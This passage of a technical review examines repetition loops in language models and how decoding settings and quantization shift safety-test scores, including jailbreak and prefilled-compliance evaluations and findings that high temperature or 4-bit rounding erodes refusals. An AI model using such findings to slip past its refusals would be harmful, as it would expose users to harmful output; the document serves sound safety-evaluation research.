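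The disagreement about size is also smaller than it first appears. On LoopBench, larger distilled Qwen models still looped less, in 62% of tasks at 7 billion parameters, 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. The newer Qwen3 models showed no such trend, with 29%, 27% and 31% at 8, 14 and 32 billion. The evidence on distillation is mixed too, since one distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped in only 15% of tasks.

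LoopBench also mixes numerical loops with loops of whole statements. In a numerical loop, a model repeats digits, often during a long calculation that produces repeating decimals anyway. Models of every type produced numerical loops, but statement loops were largely confined to reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced statement loops in 45% of tasks, compared with 0.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Pipis and colleagues similarly found that several chat models looped very little on AIME. They suggest that reasoning models loop more because their training text contains so much restating and backtracking.

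Among models without chat training, larger ones repeat less, but only up to a point. Li and colleagues tested OPT, a family of older models, and found that repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and little after that. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had three sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, continue the openings of ordinary sentences with greedy decoding. The 70-million-parameter model fell into repetition in 99% of cases, and the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models each did so in 83%.

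### What happens inside the model

Duan and colleagues studied how a model's internal state changes when a loop starts. One measure was entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token has all the probability. In a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, entropy fluctuated during normal reasoning and dropped towards zero at the start of a loop. The model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, also became almost identical from one cycle to the next.

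Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their activations and found that the model often cycled through the same few groups, in varied wording, before it began repeating text word for word. A detector based on this cycling predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens in advance. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy answers, which means that much of what precedes a loop also occurs in reasoning that turns out fine.

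The team attributes the persistence of loops to attention. The models they studied attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once a loop fills the recent text, the model attends mostly to the loop, which makes another copy even more probable.

Other research has looked for the components that do the copying. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons in the middle layers that respond to repeated patterns and neurons in higher layers that strengthen copying. It also links loops to induction heads, attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

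The same loop may arise through more than one mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon collected loops that Pythia had produced after ordinary text, then wrote a second set of prompts that already contained the repeated passage twice. The model continued both kinds of prompt with the same words. After ordinary text, it gave those words a high probability from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. After the copied passages, the probability started low and rose steeply after the second cycle, and a few heads accounted for most of the effect. Some heads were active in both conditions and others in only one. Consistent with the ten-token calculation above, top-p sampling was much less effective against repetition once the prompt contained several cycles.

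Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than observing it. Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop loops in four Gemma 4 models by permanently changing some of their components. They altered two neurons in E2B (the smallest model), three in E4B and 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model. In the 26-billion-parameter model, they disabled three of 3,840 "experts" (sub-networks, only a few of which the model uses for each token). They then tested the edited models with new random seeds on six prompts they had not used to choose the edits. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers.

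The team acknowledges that these results don't show it found a circuit for looping. All 46 loops came from four paraphrases of the original prompts. Random edits of the same size did about as well in the 26-billion-parameter model. Editing a single neuron in E2B had removed all 13 loops on the original prompts, but on new prompts it only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4, ending five and starting three. The method for ranking neurons also gave very different rankings for different loops on the same prompt.

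In the two larger models, longer answers often failed in another way after the edit. The 31-billion-parameter model could use thousands of tokens repeatedly correcting the title of one television episode. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the model lacked the fact, which no edit against repetition can supply. This fits an idea that Mahaut and Franzon take from earlier research, that repetition is a fallback when a model has no good candidate for the next token.

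### The dispute over the root cause

Researchers still disagree about whether training data, learning errors or decoding is the root cause. Their explanations partly describe different stages of the same process. Data and learning errors determine the probabilities, greedy decoding always picks the most probable token even when its lead is narrow, and self-reinforcement then widens that lead. Researchers do not yet know which of these, if fixed, would remove most loops.

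Decoding alone cannot explain repetition loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped far more often than its teacher under the same greedy decoding, and Duan and colleagues found numerical loops even at temperature 1.

Li and colleagues make the strongest claim that training data causes repetition loops. They argue that remedies based on other explanations also work by weakening what a model learns from repeated text. One such remedy merges "high-inflow" word pairs, whose second word is a likely successor to many different words. Merging only the repeated pairs worked about as well as merging all of them, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs did not help. Their test of another remedy, which changes the training objective, is less convincing. The share of repeated word pairs fell from 47% to 18% when the remedy was applied only to repeated words, but it still fell to 23% when the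 remedy was applied to an equal number of random earlier words. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on targeting repeated words, although the random selection will have included some.

The teacher and student results also complicate the explanation that loops come from training data. The teacher's text often restates points but contains few endless loops, yet the student trained on it loops. Such data may cause loops only in a model that learns it badly.

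Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared existing models trained on the same data. The test gives a model only two tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, drops the oldest token and repeats. From 96 random starting pairs, Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever in 43% of runs, and GPT-Neo-125M in 5%. The two models are similar in size and were trained by the same laboratory on the same text collection, so something other than data and size must explain the difference. This difference may not matter for real answers, because the effect vanished in four of six models when Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens in a companion study. The comparison is also observational, and Vera Zúñiga accepts that it cannot refute the training experiments of Li and colleagues.

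### From mathematics to safety prompts

Most of the recent evidence comes from contest mathematics, long calculations and logic puzzles. The Gemma 4 study used lists of facts, and the older studies mostly used continuations of Wikipedia articles and similar text. None of these loop rates was measured on harmful requests, so a rate of 76% on AIME is weak evidence of how often the same model would loop in a safety test. Ordinary chat models that give short answers will probably loop far less, as the low rate for the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B on SORRY-Bench suggests.

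The link with difficulty could still greatly affect safety scores. A stock refusal is short and easy to produce, while detailed instructions for a harmful task take many steps, some of which a small model may have learned badly. If loops follow difficulty here as they do in mathematics, they will mostly replace answers that would have complied. They would not be spread evenly across refusals and compliance, as in the example with 100 requests at the start, and excluding them would make the model look safer than it is. The pattern might also be reversed in some models. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems than on hard ones because it often got stuck after finding the answer. Researchers would need to measure the direction for each model.

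## How greedy decoding and other generation settings change a safety score

Greedy decoding makes loops more likely, yet researchers often use it in safety tests, as Kaya did in the jailbreak run described earlier. Each part of the usual argument for using it is weaker than it sounds. The argument is that greedy decoding gives the same text every time, so a test needs only one answer per prompt and the score contains no sampling noise.

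### Whether greedy answers repeat

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%.

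Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding in the graphics processor. To score each token, the processor adds up many numbers, and the rounded total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of other requests in the same batch. Usually this has no visible effect. But if the top two tokens score 18.2001 and 18.2000, a tiny rounding error can swap their ranking, and the model then continues its answer from a different token.

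Such a swap matters most in the first few words, where refusals usually begin. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". When they sampled answers to refused prompts at a temperature of 2.0, 43% of the answers diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those did not match any known refusal opening.

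Labels are more stable than wording because different texts often get the same label. Larsen's judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts for which the responses from the five seeds did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
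| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Some of these flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at temperature 1. It gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose five greedy answers were identical, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The three-way scale also added flips. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

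Answers also change between runs on ordinary capability tests. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), simply rerunning the test changed the result for 1.31% of questions, and using a different type of graphics processor changed it for 2.73%. In the rerun, 6.56% of results changed on MATH, where a model writes out a solution, but none changed on the multiple-choice sets MMLU and GPQA. A longer answer gives a small error more chances to change the result. The changes were almost evenly split, with 163 in one direction and 168 in the other, so they would barely have affected the overall score.

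### What a single greedy answer misses

One greedy answer per prompt is still fairly reproducible. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single greedy answer had the same label as the majority of the five greedy answers on 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1.0, the corresponding figure was 90.3%. But the 98.7% figure measures agreement only among greedy answers, and most users will sample from the model.

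Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses, and the refusing token has a probability of 55% on each of 100 borderline prompts. Greedy decoding gives 100 refusals, while sampling at temperature 1 gives about 55. If a safety method raises the probability to 95%, the greedy score stays at 100 and the sampled score rises by about 40 points. If another method lowers the probability from 51% to 49%, the greedy score falls from 100 to 0. Refusal probabilities vary across real prompts, which smooths out these jumps, but a greedy score can still hide a large change in how likely a model is to refuse or exaggerate a tiny one.

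Greedy decoding may also remove little noise from the overall refusal rate. Suppose that under sampling, 40 of 400 prompts each have a 50% chance of refusal and the other 360 always get the same label. The number of refusals then has a standard deviation of about 3, or 0.8 percentage points of the overall rate. The average is often stable even when individual labels are not. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) covers about 322,000 answers from nine models at three precisions and six temperatures. For vulnerable models, the rate of label flips reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

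For fine-tuned models, the randomness of training can matter far more than the randomness of sampling. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. Greedy decoding cannot remove this variation. A researcher with a limited budget will probably learn more from training a second copy than from eliminating sampling noise.

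Greedy decoding can also use more compute per answer, because an answer that loops continues until it reaches the length limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average of 10,248 tokens per greedy answer for a 2-bit build of Qwen3-32B, compared with 7,325 at temperature 0.6. This increase is specific to long reasoning tasks and would be negligible with a cap of 128 tokens.

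### Whether a higher temperature makes a model look less safe

The evidence mostly suggests that models refuse fewer requests at higher temperatures, but the effect depends on the model and on how the study counts broken text. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 440 requests from SORRY-Bench. The Llama versions always had a higher average compliance rate at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral-7B versions showed no discernible difference. Even for Llama, the ranges across training seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one fine-tuned copy might have found the opposite.

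Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, using sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens and so keep text coherent at high temperatures. At temperature 2.0, the models refused 91.9% of the time on prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. A degenerate answer counted as a lost refusal, so the other 8.1% may include some broken text. Another measure counted only coherent answers that did not refuse. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one such answer across ten samples.

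Their remedy starts each answer with greedy decoding and keeps it if it begins as a refusal. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples from the beginning. This raised the share of refusals preserved to 98.3%. However, a temperature of 2.0 is well above what developers usually recommend, so these losses are probably larger than most users would see.

Larsen measured the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, but cautions that this may reflect less coherent answers rather than safer behavior. This explanation is plausible because Larsen had disabled top-p, which let the program draw from the entire vocabulary. The judge also had no label for broken text, so a loss of fluency would have looked like an improvement in safety.

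Lowering the temperature can make a model's response to an individual prompt more or less safe. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-2-7B-chat refused a request at temperature 0.9 but complied at 0.7, though one example can't establish the average effect. Quantization and temperature don't seem to amplify each other systematically. Prasad and Pal found that their combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

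### What developers recommend

Developers usually publish recommended settings on a model card, the page that accompanies a model's weights. On the card for Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's Qwen team warns "DO NOT use greedy decoding" because it can cause worse performance and endless repetition. This warning applies to thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought before it answers. For non-thinking mode, the team recommends sampling at temperature 0.7.

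Qwen's later cards for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B also recommend sampling in both modes, but the best-practice advice for Qwen3.8-27B no longer includes the warning. The table gives the settings for general tasks. The presence penalty lowers the score of tokens that the model has already used.

| Model | Mode | Temperature | Top-p | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 to 2, if needed |
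| Qwen3-4B | non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 to 2, if needed |
| Qwen3.5-4B | thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The advice is firmer for quantized builds. In its model card for the GGUF builds of Qwen3-8B, Qwen recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 to suppress repetition.

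A default greedy run with no penalty therefore tests most of these models under conditions that their developer advises against or doesn't recommend. These conditions may also differ from the settings people use at home. Ollama's *qwen3.5:0.8b* comes with a temperature of 1 and a presence penalty of 1.5. If a researcher sets the temperature to 0 and changes nothing else, the penalty stays at 1.5, a combination that neither Qwen nor Ollama recommends.

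Recommended settings reduce loops but don't reliably prevent them. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, moving from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 reduced loops from 28.8% to 18.0% of answers for the 2-bit Qwen3-32B and raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. For a 2-bit build of Qwen3-8B, loops fell only from 94.6% to 90.2%, so it remained almost unusable. Sampling seems to help a build that is close to breaking down but do little for one that already loops on most answers. In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a 4-bit build of Gemma 4 12B also looped while sampling, at temperature 0.85.

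### Repetition penalties

Penalties change the scores of used tokens before the program picks the next one. The standard repetition penalty, θ, divides a used token's score by θ if the score is positive and multiplies it by θ if the score is negative. At θ = 1 it is off. Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the score:

new zᵢ = zᵢ − a·uᵢ − f·cᵢ.

Here uᵢ is 1 if token i has already appeared and 0 otherwise, cᵢ is the number of times it has appeared, a is the presence penalty and f is the frequency penalty.

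A presence penalty is the same size whether a token has appeared once or a hundred times, so it works best before a loop has built up. In the earlier example of a ten-token loop, each token had reached a probability of 99%. Suppose the other 1% belongs to unused tokens. At temperature 1, a presence penalty of 1.5 divides the repeated token's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which lowers its probability to 95.7%. The chance of another full repeat falls from about 90% to 64%. Sampling would escape fairly soon, but greedy decoding would continue the loop because the repeated token is still the most likely.

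A frequency penalty grows each time a token is used, even for words and punctuation that any text needs. After 50 full stops, a penalty of 0.3 has lowered the full stop's score by 15. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025), QwQ-32B with this setting and greedy decoding repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another and repeated that. A presence penalty can also damage text. Qwen warns that high values occasionally cause language mixing, which a detector for wrong scripts would mark as degenerate.

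These penalties are particularly likely to affect refusals, because refusals reuse stock phrases. In "I can't help with that. I can't provide instructions for this", the second sentence repeats words that the penalty has just made less likely. The model may then produce an odd substitute, as in the "I cannot help with thus" quoted earlier. If the substitute changes the phrase that a keyword rule matches, the rule might miss the refusal.

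Comparisons are at greater risk when a program also applies the repetition penalty to words in the prompt. Suppose one arm has a system prompt containing "I cannot help with dangerous requests", and the other arm has no system prompt. In the first arm, "I" already counts as a used token when the answer begins. If "I" has a score of 22 and "Sure" has a score of 21, a repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers "I" to 20, and greedy decoding starts the answer with "Sure". The penalty would weaken refusals only in the arm with the safety instructions. How often this happens in practice is an open question, but researchers can avoid it by using a penalty that counts only generated tokens.

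Ginart and colleagues propose an alternative that targets repeated sequences instead of single tokens. It borrows from Lempel-Ziv compression, which saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to an earlier copy. In the variant they use, a pointer to a match of L tokens that occurred D tokens ago costs

log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits,

while a new token from a vocabulary of size V costs log₂ V + 1 bits. The program computes how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed text, multiplies this number by a strength α, and adds the result to the token's score.

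With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a new token adds 18 bits. A token that extends an existing match from eight tokens to nine adds only log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits. If α is 0.1, the new token gains 1.8 points and the repeated one gains 0.02, which cuts the repeated token's probability relative to the new one by a factor of about six. A full stop that doesn't continue a long copied passage is penalized much less than it would be in a loop.

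Ginart and colleagues report that this penalty let open reasoning models use greedy decoding with no degenerate repetition and no loss of ability, while repetition rates under the standard penalties reached 4% or more. They expect it to work less well when a user asks for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" a hundred times. The penalty also applies to repeated refusal phrases, so it could still change a refusal's wording.

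### Length limits, stop tokens and templates

Some answers look degenerate because the test setup is wrong. A short length limit is especially misleading for thinking models, which may be cut off before they reach an answer. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most queries to Qwen3-4B, while Howard and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens and Larsen at 512.

The program that separates the reasoning from the answer then determines what the judge receives. If the marker that ends the reasoning is missing, the sample code on Qwen's model card treats the entire output as the answer, so the judge would label an unfinished chain of thought. Other programs may return an empty answer. In both cases, the researcher could mistake the effect of a length limit for a failure of the model.

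Stop tokens can also cause the opposite problem, an answer that continues past its proper end. If the program checks for a different end-of-sequence token from the one the model uses, it keeps generating after the turn ends. The model may then write a new user message, answer it, and continue like this up to the length limit. A wrong chat template can have the same effect, as it did in the two DeepSeek-Coder builds that Patodiya repaired without changing their weights. Templates can also differ between programs that run the same model, and Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) lists this difference among the safety concerns for local models.

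These run-on answers usually start well. A model might refuse the request, then invent a harmless question and answer it. A judge who reads the whole text could label it as compliance. Researchers can look for this fault by recording why each answer ended. If most answers in one arm hit the length limit and contain markers for new turns, the template or stop token is the first thing to check. Cutting each answer at the first such marker often recovers the intended reply, although a wrong template may have changed that reply too.

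### One setting for all arms or the best setting for each

Using the same decoding setting for every arm leaves the safety method as the only planned difference between them, but the setting may suit one arm better than another. If fine-tuning makes a model loop under greedy decoding but not at temperature 0.7, a researcher who compares greedy outputs will blame the method for loops that few users would see. Choosing a setting for each arm avoids this problem, but then the settings could cause a difference in scores. A researcher who tries ten settings for a new method and one for the baseline also gives the new method an unfair advantage.

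The best setting is also not always obvious. PhilippeEiffel, in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, notes that the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives different recommended settings in two places. A merged or newly fine-tuned model has no card, and the settings recommended for its parent model may not suit it.

When all arms come from the same original model, a shared setting seems the better default, as long as it is close to what the developer recommends. At temperature 0.7, three samples per prompt gave the same majority label as five on 96.0% of Larsen's Llama prompts, so a few samples are usually enough. The researcher can add one greedy answer per prompt with little extra computation. If a method raises the refusal rate by ten points under both settings, decoding is unlikely to explain the gain. If the gain appears only under greedy decoding, the researcher should compare the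 arms' degeneration rates before attributing the gain to the method.

When the arms are different model families, it makes more sense to run each with its developer's settings, because that compares the models as people use them. Any further tuning should give every arm the same number of attempts and select the setting with the lowest degeneration rate on harmless prompts, so that nobody chooses a setting for its safety score.

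## What quantization does to coherence and to refusal

Two builds of one model can produce very different text under the same decoding setting. On unsafe requests, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B mentioned earlier was far less coherent than the original. Quantization can change a safety score by breaking the text, but it can also make a model more or less likely to refuse, or flip many labels in both directions while the overall rate barely moves.

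Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and its 4-bit build refuses 50. The build could have produced repetitive loops in place of the ten missing refusals, or it could have complied with those ten requests. Another build might refuse 60 requests but differ from the original on 20 prompts, if it stopped refusing ten and started refusing ten others. Researchers have to compare the two models' answers to each prompt to tell these cases apart.

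### An 8-bit build as a control

Kaya made this comparison for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using two tests with greedy decoding. In the first, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model went on to produce harmful content. In the second, the model started its own reply to each of 400 jailbreaks, none of which Kaya had used to develop the test. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but recorded them in a private repository, not a public registry.

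Each model's 8-bit build served as a control, because 8-bit rounding barely changes how well a model predicts text. Even so, when the opening was supplied, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the original model's token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B.

These changes almost cancelled out. If b prompts change from harmless to harmful and c change the other way, out of n prompts, then

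share of labels changed = (b + c)/n and net shift = (b − c)/n.

For the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B, b was about 29 and c about 25, so 54 labels changed but the rate rose by only 0.7 points. The other two rates each fell by 1.2 points, and none of the three shifts was statistically significant. Run-to-run variation of the kind Larsen found cannot explain the changed labels, because rerunning 100 prompts on the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B gave identical text every time. Tiny rounding errors can apparently flip borderline answers, so a list of prompts on which a 4-bit build changed its answer is weak evidence that quantization made the model more or less safe.

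### Two shifts in opposite directions

The 4-bit builds changed more labels, and in two cases the changes did not cancel out. The table shows the net shift, in percentage points, in the share of replies that the judge labelled as complying.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model starts its own reply to a jailbreak | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

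Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate on jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8% with 4-bit quantization. The original alone complied on 54 prompts, and the 4-bit build alone complied on 13. If each changed label had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in two million tries.

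The result for Qwen3-4B shows why the separate test prompts were useful. Its 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original on the 200 development prompts, but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new prompts.

Lost coherence is unlikely to explain Llama's drop in compliance, even though the judge's scheme counts an incoherent answer as a failure to comply. The 4-bit build's perplexity on the original model's harmless replies was only about 4% higher than the original's own. For Qwen2.5-3B the increase was about 15%, yet that model's compliance with jailbreaks did not fall significantly. However, perplexity on text that the original wrote does not measure whether the build itself loops. The share of each build's answers labeled incoherent would be a more direct check.

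The 4-bit Llama refused 15.2% of benign requests worded like jailbreaks, compared with 9.5% for the original, while its refusal rate on the plainly worded safe requests in XSTest barely changed. This suggests that the 4-bit model became more sensitive to jailbreak wording, whether or not the request was harmful, rather than better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned the comparison on benign jailbreak-style requests in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

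### How truncated replies affected the estimate

Kaya also labelled 800 of the replies with supplied openings, without being told which build had written each one. Weighted to represent all 562 prompts, these labels give a shift of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, three times the judge's estimate. Llama Guard 3's labels give 11.0 points. The 4-bit build is more compliant by all three measures, but the size of the shift varies considerably between them.

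Much of the disagreement comes from the 128-token limit, which 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached. Many of these replies opened with something like a refusal and were cut off soon after they began to comply. Kaya labeled a reply harmful once it had clearly begun to provide what was requested, whereas the judge tended to do so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself. Their labels differed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones.

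Truncation does not seem to have caused the shift. On a subset of 150 prompts, the judge's estimate of the shift was 4.0 points with the usual length limit and 6.0 points with a limit three times as long. The true size of the shift is still uncertain, because the 95% interval for the human estimate runs from 6.0 to 33.4 points and Kaya was the only human annotator.

### Testing the rounding error itself

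A 4-bit build is only one of many ways to disturb a model's weights by a given amount. Perhaps any disturbance of that size would make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less so. To find out, Kaya built 16-bit models with weights

W + aE,

where W is the original weights, E is their rounding error in the 4-bit build and a is a scale. In the rounding example from earlier, a weight of 0.113 came back as 0.10, an error of −0.013. With a = 1 the weight is again 0.10. With a = −1, the error points the other way and the weight becomes 0.126. Other models had the same errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, or random noise of the same overall size.

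The table gives the net shift in compliance for each version. The Qwen2.5-3B column is for the test with supplied openings, and the Llama-3.2-3B column is for jailbreaks.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Rounding error added to 16-bit weights (a = 1) | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error (a = ½) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error (a = 2) | +10.7 | −17.8 |
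| Reversed error (a = −1) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

In both models the shift grew with the size of the real error, and the estimate changed sign when Kaya reversed the error. The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. So the direction of each shift seems to depend on the particular rounding error, not just its size.

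A simple approximation helps to explain this pattern. Let mⱼ be the margin by which a model prefers refusing to complying on prompt j. If weight i has a rounding error eᵢ, and gᵢⱼ measures how strongly that weight affects the margin, then

new mⱼ ≈ mⱼ + Σᵢ gᵢⱼeᵢ.

The sum scales in proportion to the errors and changes sign if they all do. With random errors, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts are close calls, ten just on the side of refusing and ten just on the side of complying. If rounding lowers the refusal margin on all 20, ten refusals turn into compliance and no compliant answers turn into refusals. If it lowers the margin on half of each group and raises it on the other half, five labels change each way and the refusal rate stays the same.

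Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam (2026) found that treating rounding as random noise underestimated how many refusals would change, and that the refusals that changed were those that had been weakest at full precision. In a study of sixteen models, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of just adding noise to them.

The evidence is also less clear for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, and the overall average is close to zero only because the three random-noise versions shifted in the opposite direction. Testing more random versions would show whether part of Llama's shift is a general response to disturbance.

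### Refusal losses with stable text scores

Kadadekar looked for builds that score well on text quality but refuse less. The study covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each of its 51 rows is one model in one format. Forty are GGUF versions, including the baselines, and eleven are AWQ or GPTQ builds. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if its BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

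Nine builds met this definition, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. Seven of them used AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures across each model's formats. For each of the 36 pairings, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others, so a good quality score did not justify skipping a safety test.

The Banterhearts research project gives more detail on text quality in *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) and on safety in *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026). The refusal losses in the paper match the keyword rule's figures in these reports, but a language-model judge usually found smaller losses. The table shows changes from the 16-bit original in points, and the share of 4-grams that repeat an earlier one.

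| Build | BERTScore | Repeated 4-grams, original → build | Refusal, keyword rule | Refusal, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | 0.4% → 4.6% | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | 0.4% → 15.2% | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | 0.1% → 2.3% | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | 0.1% → 4.1% | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | 0.8% → 4.1% | −55.5 | −28.1 |
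| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AWQ | −13.7 | 0.8% → 2.3% | −24.5 | −16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | −13.0 | 0.8% → 7.6% | −47.7 | −29.5 |

For these AWQ and GPTQ builds, the losses remain large whichever measure is used. The choice of measure matters more for the two GGUF builds among the nine. Under the keyword rule, Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S lost 13.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K lost 12.3. Under the model judge, each lost less than 4 points and would not have counted as a hidden danger.

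### Two explanations for the same data

The paper and the two technical reports are not independent studies. Both reports list only a "Research Team" as author, but the project's overview page, *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints*, describes the research as Kadadekar's own. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) combines the quality scores from one report with the safety scores from the other into the same 51 rows. The paper and both reports also give the same total of 48,603 answers to the safety prompts. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence that the refusal losses would recur in another experiment.

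The two reports disagree about why the Llama-3.2-1B builds scored higher on text quality than the original model. *Technical Report 134* argues that the builds complied with harmful requests and so wrote longer, more coherent text than a short refusal. This explanation doesn't fit how quality was measured. The scores came from ordinary tasks such as summarization, question answering and creative writing, which gave the original little reason to refuse. The builds' answers on these tasks were also 11% to 14% shorter than the original's.

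*Technical Report 125* instead calls the gains artifacts of degenerate text that happened to resemble the reference answers. Repetition did increase, especially in the GPTQ build, but the AWQ build gained almost as much BERTScore with far less repetition. The gains were larger still on ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order. ROUGE-L rose from 0.27 to 0.52 for AWQ and 0.54 for GPTQ. Repeating a sentence usually lowers this score, because the copies make the answer longer without matching more of the reference. Repetition alone is therefore a poor explanation for such large gains.

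A difference in software could explain these results better. The GGUF versions, including the originals used as baselines, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. If the two programs formatted prompts or ended answers differently, that could change text quality and refusal at the same time.

Some of the other results also look like formatting effects. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Phi-2 scored 8% in its original form and 71% as a GPTQ build. Rounding the weights cannot have added that much scientific knowledge, and the team attributes the jump to answers that the scoring program could read more easily. Phi-2's most common refusal opening also changed, from an apology to "answer 1 research and identify". The prompt format could have been wrong for the model, although a badly damaged build might also write this.

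The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B both ran in Transformers, but by the keyword rule the AWQ build refused 59.5% of harmful requests and the GPTQ build refused 36.4%. That gap must come from the builds themselves, so the program used to run a model cannot fully explain the differences in refusal rates.

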